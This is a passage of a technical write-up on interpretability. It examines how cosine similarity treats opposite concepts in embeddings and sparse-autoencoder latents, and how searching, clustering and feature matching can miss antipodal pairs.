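Opposites usually have a lot in common. "Hot" and "cold" are both adjectives that describe temperature, and both apply to soup, weather and bathwater. If a network represents all of this, the vectors for the two words share a large part and differ only in a contrast, which may be small. The relative size of these two parts determines the cosine.

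Write the two vectors as a = c + u and b = c − u. Here c is the shared part (not the constant vector of an SAE), and u is the contrast, at a right angle to c. In the dot product, the mixed terms cancel:

a · b = (c + u) · (c − u) = ‖c‖² − ‖u‖²

By Pythagoras' theorem, both vectors have a squared length of ‖c‖² + ‖u‖², so

cos(a, b) = (‖c‖² − ‖u‖²) / (‖c‖² + ‖u‖²)

| Size of the shared part | Cosine of the two opposites | What they look like |
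|---|---|---|
| ‖c‖ = 3‖u‖ | (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8 | Synonyms |
| ‖c‖ = ‖u‖ | 0 | Unrelated concepts |
| c = 0 | −1 | An antipodal pair |

The middle row is compatible with the antonym latents in Gemma 2 2B, whose cosines resembled those of random pairs.

Any two vectors of equal length fit this form, with c as half their sum and u as half their difference, so we can't use the formula to determine whether two concepts are opposites. It does help us interpret a cosine, because the contrast u accounts for (1 − cos)/2 of each vector's squared length. That share is 10% at a cosine of 0.8 and 1% at 0.98.

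*A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) cites a definition of antonyms as words that share all their contextually relevant properties but one. Under this definition, high cosines between antonyms are unsurprising. Suppose a network stored 20 such properties on perpendicular axes, all with equal strength, and two antonyms had opposite signs on one of them. Their cosine would be (19 − 1)/20 = 0.9. Two loose synonyms that differ a little on many axes could easily have a lower cosine.

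### Antonyms in embedding models

Text embedding models turn a word or a longer text into a single vector, and search engines compare these vectors by cosine similarity. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. People talk about hot and cold things in much the same way, so antonyms can have cosine similarities as high as those of synonyms. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes this long-standing problem in a study of Turkish synonyms.

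Luisto compared the cosine similarities of antonym and synonym pairs in models ranging from word2vec, a 2013 word embedding model, to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and found similar distributions for both. But the vectors contain information that separates the two kinds of pair. With text-embedding-3-large, a small neural network told antonyms from synonyms with 85% accuracy on words it had not seen in training, while logistic regression, a linear method, reached only 52%.

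A linear method would struggle to identify antonyms if each pair differs along its own axis, such as temperature for hot and cold or size for big and small, because there would be no single direction of oppositeness shared by all antonym pairs. A linear rule applied to the difference between two vectors also depends on word order, since swapping the words reverses the difference but leaves them antonyms.

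The same gap between cosine and trained classifiers appears inside language models. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) found that after the first layers of GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, cosines hardly distinguished synonyms from antonyms. Diera and Scherp also trained linear probes to sort word pairs into five groups: synonyms, antonyms, more general terms, more specific terms and unrelated words. The probe recognised 98% of the antonyms at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B and 73% in GPT-2.

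For the cosine test, the model processed the words without a surrounding sentence, while for the probe test it read both words in a sentence such as "The word A relates to B", and the probe received an average over all the tokens. The model may have worked out the relation while reading the sentence. The probe result therefore shows that Llama can recognise antonyms, but not that the vector for each word stores the contrast in a separate place.

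### Negated sentences

Negating a long sentence changes only a word or two, so the contrast should be small. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an extreme example with SONAR, a sentence embedding model. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. By the formula, the contrast made up 2% of the squared length for the harmless change and 1% for the negation.

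*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured the effect of "not" in models that match captions to images. On average, adding "not" shifted a concept's vector by 31% of its length. If the vectors for "X" and "not X" have equal lengths, their cosine is 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. The shifts for different concepts had fairly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them.

This suggests that the model adds something like a marker for negation. If it reversed the vector for X instead, the shift would be −2X, which is 200% of the vector's length and would point in a different direction for each concept. The marker also carries some usable information, because ranking images by the shift alone put them in the right order for the negated caption 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

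Models that match text to sound have a similar weakness. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that negated descriptions were slightly closer to their affirmative versions than to paraphrases.

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built about 63,000 pairs of documents to test document search. A language model edited one document in each pair to support the opposite of a claim in the original, for example by changing "will return to normal" to "often remains elevated". The paper then compared how three search methods scored the two versions for the same query: BM25, an older method that counts matching words, and two methods that use embeddings.

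| Search method | Original scored higher, all edits | Original scored higher, edits under 2% of the text |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 69% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 56% | 58% |
| Jina v5 | 52% | 56% |

The embedding models performed close to chance. BM25 doesn't account for negation either, and it probably ranked the originals higher because the edits removed words that matched the query. Not every edit clearly reversed the original claim. In a sample of 120 pairs, one human judge agreed in 88% of cases that the edited document no longer supported the claim, but the other agreed in only 58%.

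Training can make embeddings more sensitive to negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tuned a text encoder on synthetic examples, which improved its scores on negation benchmarks and left its general performance about the same. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that such training makes dense retrieval generalize less well. Making opposites dissimilar also isn't always an improvement, because a search engine often should return documents on both sides of a question.

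### Subtracting the mean

If the shared part hides the contrast, an obvious fix is to subtract it. Researchers often centre a set of vectors by subtracting their average from each one. If the set contains only a and b, the average is c, so centring leaves u and −u, which have a cosine similarity of exactly −1.

The same thing happens with two classes of text. Suppose a researcher records activations for equal numbers of happy and sad texts. The class averages, or centroids, are μ₁ and μ₂, and the overall mean is m = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2. After centring, the centroids are

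μ₁ − m = (μ₁ − μ₂)/2

μ₂ − m = −(μ₁ − μ₂)/2

Once the mean of all the texts is subtracted, the centroids of the happy and sad texts point in exactly opposite directions, but so would the centroids of baseball reports and recipes. The cosine of −1 follows from the arithmetic, whatever the network has learned. This is true even when the classes are unequal in size. If 90% of the texts are happy, the happy centroid is nine times closer to the mean than the sad one, but the two are still in opposite directions from it.

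The effect weakens with more classes. If k equal-sized classes have centred centroids of equal length, their pairwise cosines average −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three classes and −0.09 for twelve. Centring alone therefore doesn't explain why "happy" and "sad" were far apart among the twelve emotions in Gemma 3 1B.

To test whether two classes lie on opposite sides of a reference point, a researcher can subtract a mean calculated from other text, such as a general sample of web pages, from each class's centroid. The centroids then point in exactly opposite directions only if this mean lies on the line segment between them, which the subtraction doesn't guarantee.

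### Rescaling without changing the model

Cosines also depend on the scale of each coordinate, which training doesn't always determine. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender models, which give each user and item a vector and predict the user's interest in the item from the dot product of their vectors. If we multiply one coordinate of every item vector by 3 and divide the same coordinate of every user vector by 3, all the predictions stay the same.

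Take the items (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the user (2, 1):

| Scaling of the items' second coordinate | Item vectors | User vector | Predictions | Cosine of the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1/3 | (1, 1/3) and (1, −1/3) | (2, 3) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| × 1 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| × 3 | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

The first coordinate is the shared part and the second is the contrast, so rescaling changes their relative size. The same two items can therefore have a cosine similarity near 1, near 0 or near −1 in three models that make identical predictions.

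Whether a model can be rescaled this way depends on how its training penalises large weights. Steck and colleagues show that a penalty on the product of the two learned matrices allows any rescaling of this kind. In an extreme case, one such rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. A separate penalty on each matrix fixes the scales and so makes the cosines unique, but they may not be the best measure of similarity in meaning. Steck and colleagues proved this for linear models and expect similar or larger problems in deep ones.

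*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the ambiguity disappears when an appropriate training objective keeps all vectors at length one. This is compatible with the original paper, which also suggests training with cosine similarity. Rescaling the vectors to length one after training is not enough, because it doesn't change their cosines. For example, (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8 both before and after rescaling.

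Language models have a similar freedom at their output. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the probability of a next token depends on the dot product of a context vector and a token vector. Multiplying the token vectors by any invertible matrix, and the context vectors by the inverse of its transpose, leaves every probability unchanged. This can change the cosines between tokens, so different sets of cosines can give the same training loss.

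How far this undermines cosines depends on where in the network one measures them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) analyzes this for attention heads, which compare vectors called queries and keys. In ordinary attention, transforming the keys by any invertible matrix and compensating in the queries can change the cosine between two keys without changing what the network computes. The same transformation does not affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines there.

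Yao and colleagues accept that the cosines in a specific trained network are facts about that network, but argue that anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion should first check that the cosines stay stable across training runs.

### A component that every vector shares

In some models, nearly all vectors point in a similar direction, whatever the text is about. This uneven spread of vectors across directions is called anisotropy. Parupudi (2026) found in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* that pairs of random sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.996 in GPT-2.

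Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared component, identical for all sentences, and an individual part of fixed length at a right angle to it. If the individual parts of random sentences are unrelated on average, a mean cosine of 0.996 implies that they make up only 0.4% of the squared length. Two sentences with exactly opposite individual parts would then have a cosine of 0.996 − 0.004 = 0.992, and all other pairs would fall between that value and 1, the cosine of duplicates.

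Parupudi compared cosine with 18 other measures on 19 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs, scoring each measure by its rank correlation with the datasets' similarity labels. The models fell into two groups, according to whether the coordinate with the largest variance held more than 1% of the total variance.

| | Ten evenly spread models | Nine crowded models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of cosine | 0.602 | 0.324 |
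| Average gain from the best alternative | 0.001 | 0.055 |
| Average score of cosine after removing the ten main directions of variance | 0.014 lower | 0.417 |

Cosine was therefore about as good as any simple measure for the evenly spread models, which include most models trained for search and similarity. For the crowded models, measures that limit the influence of large coordinates, such as comparing the coordinates' rank order, did better. Removing the ten main directions from the crowded models erased 87% of this advantage, while removing ten random directions erased only 10%. This is good evidence that a few dominant directions cause cosine's weaker performance on these models.

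The training method alone doesn't determine whether a model's vectors are crowded or evenly spread. E5-Mistral was crowded despite being trained for cosine comparisons, and multilingual BERT was evenly spread without such training, so it is safer to measure a model's variance than to judge by how it was trained. But calling cosine "reliable" here means only that no other simple measure ranks sentence pairs much better. An evenly spread model can still give opposites a high cosine because they may share a topic, even when no component is common to all vectors.

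The activations that SAEs take as input can be even more uneven. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models, including 78% in Gemma 2 2B. The cause is a few enormous values at certain tokens. Leaving out the first token reduced the share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%.

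Centring doesn't solve this problem, because subtracting the mean leaves the variance unchanged. It can even create false opposites. The centred vectors (10, 1) and (−10, 1) have a cosine of −0.98, although they agree on the second coordinate, which may be the one that matters. Some researchers therefore also remove the main direction. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation papers, centred the vectors, removed one direction and standardised the coordinates, which lowered the median cosine between papers from 0.833 to −0.010. Removing the main direction assumes that it contains nothing useful, which was not true of the evenly spread models in Parupudi's test.

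### Whitening and the causal inner product

Whitening goes further and rescales the centred vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. If μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly the coordinates vary and vary together, then the dot product of two whitened vectors is

s(x, y) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

*Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) uses this measure to compare separately trained encoders. Rescaling does not affect the measure, because any invertible linear transformation of the vectors also changes Σ, and the two changes cancel. Dividing s by the lengths of the whitened vectors gives a cosine with the same property.

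*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports that whitening lowered the average cosine between random BERT vectors from 0.821 to 0.002. An average near zero is almost guaranteed after centring, so it doesn't show that the new cosines match meaning any better. Whitening also gives every direction equal weight, so it amplifies directions that vary little, which may be mostly noise.

Whitening destroys all information about similarity when there are too few vectors. If n vectors span n − 1 dimensions after centring, whitening them with their own covariance matrix gives every pair the same cosine, −1/(n − 1). For two vectors this is −1, as with the two centroids. For 101 vectors it is −0.01, which could be mistaken for evidence that all 101 concepts are independent.

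Park and colleagues give whitening a different justification. They start from concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as language and gender in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", and look for a dot product that makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular. They call it a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two such concepts are uncorrelated. This leads to

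⟨g, h⟩ = gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ h

where g and h are concept directions and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the model's token vectors.

The assumption doesn't determine a unique dot product. In d dimensions, the matrix that defines a dot product has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, and making d directions perpendicular to one another fixes only d(d − 1)/2 of them, so the other d must be chosen. Park and colleagues make the simplest choice and acknowledge that they have no principle for it.

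They tested the formula on 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related concepts, such as pairs of languages, overlapped. They also used the formula to build steering vectors. Steering from male to female made "queen" more likely relative to "king", but did not change the likelihood of "King" relative to "king".

The perpendicular pairs are the weaker part of this evidence, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* finds the same orthogonality almost everywhere, even where it should not occur. A better test of the formula is whether it gives related concepts the right overlaps and can be used to steer the model without side effects.

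The causal inner product can be used to test whether one contrast between words is related to another, but not to discover that "hot" and "cold" are opposites. Park and colleagues represent a concept by the difference between two words, such as "queen" minus "king", which cancels the part the words share. The direction from male to female is then the reverse of the direction from female to male by definition.

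### Splitting the cosine by axis

Another approach keeps the shared part and reports it separately. The cosine of two unit vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. In the first example, where ‖c‖ = 3‖u‖, the cosine of 0.8 is the sum of +0.9 from the shared part and −0.1 from the contrast. The negative term shows that the vectors point in opposite directions along the contrast, which can't be seen from the total alone.

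In practice nobody knows c and u in advance, so the method needs axes that correspond to recognisable properties. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, find them with independent component analysis (ICA). ICA centres and whitens the vectors, then rotates them to make the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. The rotation doesn't change any cosine but concentrates each one in fewer terms.

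In 300-dimensional GloVe word embeddings, the cosine similarity between "ultraviolet" and "light" is 0.485. An axis related to the spectrum contributes 0.535 × 0.554 = 0.296, or about 61% of the total, and the next largest contribution is 0.030. Yamagiwa and colleagues matched more than 100 axes across GloVe, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M.

For opposites, the useful terms would be large and negative. Yamagiwa and colleagues test only for large positive terms because they are looking for shared meaning, but the same test could search for contrasts. Under their model of chance, the terms are symmetric around zero with a standard deviation of 1/d, or about 0.003 in 300 dimensions, so a term of −0.1 would stand out as clearly as one of +0.1. The test would work best if ICA put a contrast on a single axis. A contrast spread over many axes would produce many small negative terms that are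 hard to tell from noise.

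## What goes wrong when features are searched or clustered?

Most tools for exploring an SAE either rank its latents by similarity to a query or cluster them. Antipodal pairs cause problems for both, because two latents that share an axis can end up at opposite ends of a ranking or in different clusters. Comparing when the latents fire instead of where they point often doesn't help.

### The far end of the list

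On Neuronpedia, for example, the page for a GPT-2 small latent that fires on words about opposites lists the most similar of the SAE's 24,576 latents. Programmers can run the same kind of search with Neuronpedia's *Inference Server*, which takes a latent or any other vector and returns the latents with the most similar decoder vectors. Such lists are usually short. A comparable function in Goodfire's *Accessing Features* returns ten neighbours by default.

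In an SAE with 16,384 latents, the exact antipode of a query comes last of the 16,383 other latents. To see how lopsided this is, compare its cosine of −1 with what chance produces. For random vectors in d dimensions, the probability of a cosine above t falls roughly as exp(−dt²/2). Among N of them, about N exp(−dt²/2) should therefore exceed t, and this number drops to one at

t = √(2 ln N / d)

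With N = 16,384 and d = 2,304, t is about 0.09. This is smaller than the extremes of ±0.12 given earlier because it applies to one query rather than to all pairs in the dictionary. In a random dictionary with one antipode added, the top ten results would be accidental matches with cosines of at most about 0.09, and the only latent with a real connection to the query would rank last.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measured the cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and found values well above the random level. In some of these SAEs, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. The top of a real search list therefore often contains latents that are geometrically related to the query, which makes the missing antipode harder to notice. These results also make 0.09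 too low a threshold for calling a cosine unusual. A better test compares the query's lowest cosine with the lowest cosines of other latents in the same SAE.

The simplest fix is to read both the top and the bottom of the ranking. Neuronpedia's interface already allows this, because it can return a latent's raw vector and search with any vector. A user can multiply the vector by −1 and search again, and the new list will start with the latents that ranked last in the old one.

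Ranking by absolute cosine also brings the antipode to the top, but mixes it with near-duplicates. In the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, nine of the ten decoder pairs with the largest absolute cosines point in opposite directions. In layer 20, all ten do. Two layer 20 latents that both fire on "the" are probably near-duplicates, but their cosine of 0.83 ranks them below all ten opposed pairs. Someone who used absolute cosine to delete redundant latents would start by deleting latents that cover the other half of an axis.

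### Latents that never fire together

Correlations between firing patterns are also little help in finding a latent's opposite-polarity partner. Two latents that cover opposite halves of one axis should never fire on the same token, but if they are sparse, the correlation between their firing patterns is still close to zero.

Suppose each latent fires with probability p and the two never fire together. Let A and B be 1 when the respective latent fires and 0 otherwise. The product AB is always 0, so the covariance is 0 − p². Each indicator has variance p(1 − p), which gives

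corr(A, B) = −p² / (p(1 − p)) = −p/(1 − p)

Two latents that never fire on the same token have a correlation of −1 if each fires on half of all tokens. If each fires on only 1% of tokens, their correlation is about −0.01, which is the lowest possible at that firing rate.

In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) studied trained SAEs with 20,480 latents, of which 64 fire on an average token of GPT-2 large, so the average latent fires on 0.31% of tokens. Two latents that fire at this rate but never together have a correlation of −0.003. Across about 209 million pairs, Levinson found that 76% of correlations were negative, with a median of about −0.0005, while the most strongly co-active pairs reached about +0.13. Sorting by the most negative correlation would not isolate the sparse opposites either, because only latents that fire often can have a strongly negative correlation.

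The problem is the scale of the measure more than a shortage of data. Levinson used 35 million tokens, on which two independent latents with the average firing rate would fire together about 340 times, so a count of zero would be clear evidence that they exclude each other. But if two independent latents each fire on 0.01% of tokens, the expected count is only 0.35, and zero would be the most likely result.

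Other measures of co-activation have related weaknesses. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses normalised mutual information, which measures how much we learn about whether one latent fired from knowing whether the other did. It ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores the direction of the relationship. For two latents that never fire together, the formulas give:

| Share of tokens on which each latent fires | Correlation | Normalised mutual information |
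|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | 0.002 |
| 10% | −0.11 | 0.03 |
| 30% | −0.43 | 0.22 |
| 50% | −1 | 1 |

In the last row, the pair gets the same mutual information as two latents that always fire together, so the measure can't distinguish dense opposites from duplicates. In the first row, the measure makes the pair look unrelated. Counting firings by text instead of by token can also hide that two latents are mutually exclusive. For example, a latent for early tokens and one for late tokens never fire on the same token, but both fire somewhere in almost every text.

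In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare latents by the cosine of their firing strengths, without subtracting the mean. Since firing strengths are never negative, this score runs from 0 to 1, and latents that never fire together get 0, however often each one fires. They prove that this score and the decoder cosine can vary independently, even in SAEs that reconstruct every activation perfectly. Two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or have perpendicular decoder vectors and always fire in proportion to each other.

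Measuring causal effects in the same way doesn't help. Suvorikova and colleagues define a causal similarity by removing each latent's contribution on every input and comparing the resulting changes in the model's output. Removing a latent that isn't firing changes nothing, so if two latents never fire together, at least one of the two changes is zero on every input and their causal similarity is exactly 0. Pushing along both vectors avoids this problem because it works even when a latent isn't firing.

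A measure that corrects for firing rates can detect exclusion between sparse latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, borrow the Ising model from physics. It gives each latent a base firing rate and each pair a coupling J, which is negative if the two fire together less often than the rest of the model predicts. For two latents considered alone, it works out as

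J = ¼ ln( p₁₁p₀₀ / p₁₀p₀₁ )

where p₁₁ is the probability that both fire, p₀₀ that neither does, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ that only one does. If each latent fires on 1% of tokens and they fire together a hundred times less often than chance predicts, their correlation is −0.01 but J is about −1.2. As p₁₁ approaches zero, J falls without limit.

Bhalla and colleagues tested five measures on nine latents from SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings and the conditional probability of firing together grouped the latents most clearly, while decoder cosine and the ordinary correlation of firing strengths failed. The test was small, and its aim was to find latents that represent parts of the same concept, not opposites. Latents for Monday and Tuesday can be mutually exclusive without pointing in opposite directions, so a strongly negative coupling indicates an antipodal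 pair only if the decoder cosine is also near −1.

### Averages that cancel

The sign problem also affects clustering, because opposite vectors cancel when averaged. The standard method, k-means, represents each cluster by its centroid, the average of its members. It assigns every vector to the nearest centroid, recalculates the centroids and repeats. If a cluster contains only u and −u, its centroid is zero, which has no direction.

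Averaging near-opposites is worse, because the result looks like a valid direction. The average of (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1) is (0, 0.1), which has a cosine of only about 0.1 with either of them. Clustering by cosine usually scales this average to length one, so the small component that the two vectors share becomes the entire cluster center.

K-means seldom puts u and −u in the same cluster, because no two unit vectors are further apart. Each cluster contains vectors that point in roughly the same direction. This suits a researcher looking for latents that write in similar directions, but one who wants every latent on an axis will usually find only one polarity in a given cluster.

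Linking similar vectors in a graph has the same effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) links two decoder vectors of a Mistral-7B SAE if their cosine similarity is at least 0.5, and treats each connected set as a cluster. Each link spans at most 60°, so connecting u to −u takes at least three links and two intermediate latents, and an isolated antipodal pair ends up in separate clusters. But the analysis was meant to find groups of latents that share a few dimensions, and an antipodal pair is about the simplest such group, since both latents lie on one line.

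### Clustering by axis

To group vectors by axis, we can replace the cosine with its square, which is the same for u and −u. The centroid also needs replacing. For a cluster of unit vectors g, the best axis is the unit vector x that maximises the sum of squared cosines:

Σ (g · x)² = xᵀ (Σ ggᵀ) x

The solution is the leading eigenvector of the matrix Σ ggᵀ, the direction that the matrix stretches most. Reversing any g leaves ggᵀ unchanged, so vectors pointing in opposite directions can't cancel in the sum.

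Take the three vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The opposite vectors cancel in the average, which leaves a centroid pointing along (0.8, 0.6), about 37° from the horizontal axis that two of the three vectors share. The matrix is

Σ ggᵀ = [2.64 0.48; 0.48 0.36]

with a semicolon between its two rows. Its leading eigenvector is about 11° from the horizontal. It leans towards the third vector but is closer to the axis of the other two.

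Dhillon, Marcotte and Roshan (2003) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Diametrical Clustering for identifying Anti-Correlated Gene Clusters*. It starts with k clusters and the leading axis of each. It assigns every vector to the axis that gives the largest squared cosine, recalculates the axes, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. Dhillon and colleagues prove that no step lowers the total squared cosine, and report that 15 to 20 rounds are typical. As with k-means, the user must choose k, and the result can depend on the starting clusters.

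A second phase splits each cluster in two according to the sign of g · x. If all the vectors in a cluster point the same way, one half is empty, so the method doesn't create opposing groups where none exist. The user learns which vectors share an axis and which way each one points along it.

In a forum thread called *What packages needed for anti-correlated clustering?*, Peter Langfelder explained that the members of a cluster can't all be anti-correlated with one another, because if A is anti-correlated with B and B with C, then A and C are probably positively correlated. For vectors, if the cosines between A and B and between B and C are both −0.9, the cosine between A and C is at least 0.62.

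### The same choice in gene expression

Dhillon and colleagues studied gene expression, or how active each gene is under different conditions. Biologists group genes whose activity rises and falls together, because such genes often serve the same function. But genes with opposite patterns can also be related. In yeast, SER3 is a gene for making the amino acid serine and CHA1 is a gene for breaking it down, and their activity has a correlation of −0.7. An ordinary clustering method would put them in unrelated groups.

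When Dhillon and colleagues applied their method to 5,246 yeast genes measured in 300 experiments, it put SER3 and CHA1 on opposite sides of one cluster. Another cluster had genes for acquiring iron on one side and a gene for storing excess iron on the other. They also took pairs of yeast genes and compared the functions a public database lists for the two genes in each pair. Strongly correlated pairs had a high overlap in function, as expected, but so did strongly anti-correlated pairs.

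The method did not clearly improve on others by general measures of cluster quality. On a set of 517 human genes, it tied with CLICK, an established method, on similarity within clusters, but its clusters were less well separated. Dhillon and colleagues point out that it wasn't designed to optimise these scores.

Mixing opposites can also do harm, as Mason, Fan and colleagues (2009) found in *Signed weighted gene co-expression network analysis of transcriptional regulation*. They compared two ways of turning a correlation r between genes into the strength of a network link. An unsigned network starts from |r|, and a signed network from (1 + r)/2. Raising the result to a power, by default 6 for unsigned networks and 12 for signed ones, weakens the low values:

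| Correlation between two genes | Unsigned link strength | Signed link strength |
|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| −0.8 | 0.26 | almost 0 |

The two networks link positively correlated pairs with almost the same strength. The unsigned network also links negatively correlated pairs strongly, but the signed network links them about as weakly as uncorrelated pairs.

Mason and colleagues built both networks from over 17,000 genes in mouse embryonic stem cells. When the experimenters suppressed Oct4, a gene that keeps stem cells unspecialised, some genes became more active and others less active. The unsigned network mixed both kinds in one large group. The signed network separated out a smaller group containing Oct4 and other genes with the same role. In the unsigned network, the members of this smaller group were scattered through the large one, and no way of cutting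 the cluster tree would have recovered the group. Independent data supported the grouping, since proteins made by Oct4 and related genes bound to its members almost twice as often as to other genes. In the abstract, Mason and colleagues also credit the signed network with finding a group linked to cell specialisation, but in the body of the paper they list that group as preserved in both networks.

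*Gene co-expression analysis for functional classification and gene–disease predictions* explains how such mixing spreads. Two negatively correlated genes each have their own positively correlated partners, so linking the two can put both sets of partners in one group.

These findings are compatible because diametrical clustering restores the sign after grouping the genes, whereas an unsigned network discards it permanently. A signed network can also recover opposites after grouping. Mason and colleagues correlate each gene with a summary profile of the group, and a strongly negative value identifies genes that may repress the group. This amounts to checking both ends of a ranking. *Is My Network Module Preserved and Reproducible?* concludes that the choice between signed and unsigned networks depends on the application, and that researchers have used both successfully.

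The precedent only partly applies to SAEs. Gene expression profiles vary in both directions around their average, so two genes can easily have a correlation of −0.7. The firing patterns of sparse latents can't be that negatively correlated, so diametrical clustering of those patterns would find only opposite pairs of dense latents. It should work better on decoder vectors. But anti-correlated genes were worth finding because they shared a function, and in the blinded audit of SAE latents, opposite directions hardly ever had opposite meanings.

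### How recent studies group latents

Recent studies of SAEs mostly group latents by positive similarity, which suits their goals but doesn't group opposites together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) clusters latents of a driving model that tend to fire on the same scenes. It keeps 258 of 384 latents, excluding those that fire on fewer than 0.5% or more than 50% of scenes, and links two latents if their correlation exceeds a positive threshold. It therefore never directly links negatively correlated latents, even when the correlation is strong. The most frequent latent it keeps fires on 46.5% of scenes, so its correlation with an equally frequent opposite could be as low as −0.87.

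*Anatomy of Post-Training* links latents by mutual information, which ignores sign, so it could link an opposite-polarity pair. It keeps the top 1% of pairs by this measure and finds 814 clusters in the resulting graph. But it drops clusters of fewer than four latents, so an opposite-polarity pair appears only as part of a larger cluster, and the link weights there don't distinguish opposites from duplicates.

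Among these studies, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) uses the method most similar to diametrical clustering. It groups the 16,384 decoder vectors of a Gemma 2 9B SAE by the low-dimensional subspace they span. A subspace that contains u also contains −u, so the method can put opposites together. Dhillon and colleagues had suggested this kind of extension from lines to higher-dimensional objects. But Levinson was looking for triangles and more complex shapes, and kept only clusters with an estimated dimension of at least three. This filter removes a lone antipodal pair, because the pair spans a single dimension.

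Visual maps also make opposite features hard to find. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, uses UMAP to plot decoder vectors on a plane. UMAP is designed to keep near neighbours close together, and opposite vectors are as far from being neighbours as two vectors can be. The study uses its maps only for exploration, but a reader who explores the area around a latent is unlikely to find its opposite there.

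*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) also tried UMAP on decoder vectors, from two models of gene activity in single cells, and got shapeless clouds. It attributes this to the vectors being almost perpendicular (average cosine 0.0007) and instead links latents that fire together. The near-zero average doesn't rule out antipodal pairs, because positive and negative cosines cancel and a few hundred pairs would hardly affect an average over millions of cosines. A map could still show these pairs by linking any two latents with a decoder cosine below, say, −0.9, wherever UMAP placed them.

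## How should features be matched across dictionaries and models?

To match features, a researcher pairs latents from two dictionaries, whereas searching and clustering compare latents within one. The researcher can then check whether a feature reappears in a second SAE or reuse its label there. If both SAEs reconstruct the same activations, their decoder vectors share coordinates and can be compared by cosine. Two separately trained models don't share coordinates, and two layers of one model share them only in part. Matching then requires a learned map, joint training, or a comparison of when latents fire on the same text.

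### Order, scale and sign

Two SAEs can compute the same function with different weights. Reordering the latents doesn't change the output, as long as each latent keeps its own encoder and decoder vectors. Doubling a ReLU latent's encoder vector and bias while halving its decoder vector doesn't change the output either, although most training methods prevent this by keeping decoder vectors at length one.

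The order of the latents and the sign of each decoder vector are both arbitrary in a signed dictionary, so one with n latents has 2ⁿ equivalent versions for every ordering. At best, a researcher can recover it up to order and sign, so absolute cosine is the right way to compare two signed dictionaries. The sign matters in a non-negative dictionary, so absolute cosine discards information the SAE has learned.

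*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses absolute cosine for non-negative SAEs, and justifies this with a theorem from sparse coding. Suppose that at most k latents are active at once, and that no two different sets of k firing strengths give the same output. Then, given enough varied data, any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly must be identical up to order and multiplication by non-zero factors. The theorem allows negative factors because it allows negative firing strengths. If a latent fires with strength 3 in one SAE and the factor is −1, its partner must fire with strength −3, which a non-negative SAE can't do. For non-negative SAEs, the factors must therefore be positive, so matching features point in the same direction.

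The simplest failure involves two non-negative dictionaries that each contain u and −u. There are two ways to pair them up:

| Assignment | Signed total | Absolute total |
|---|---|---|
| u with u, −u with −u | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| u with −u, −u with u | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

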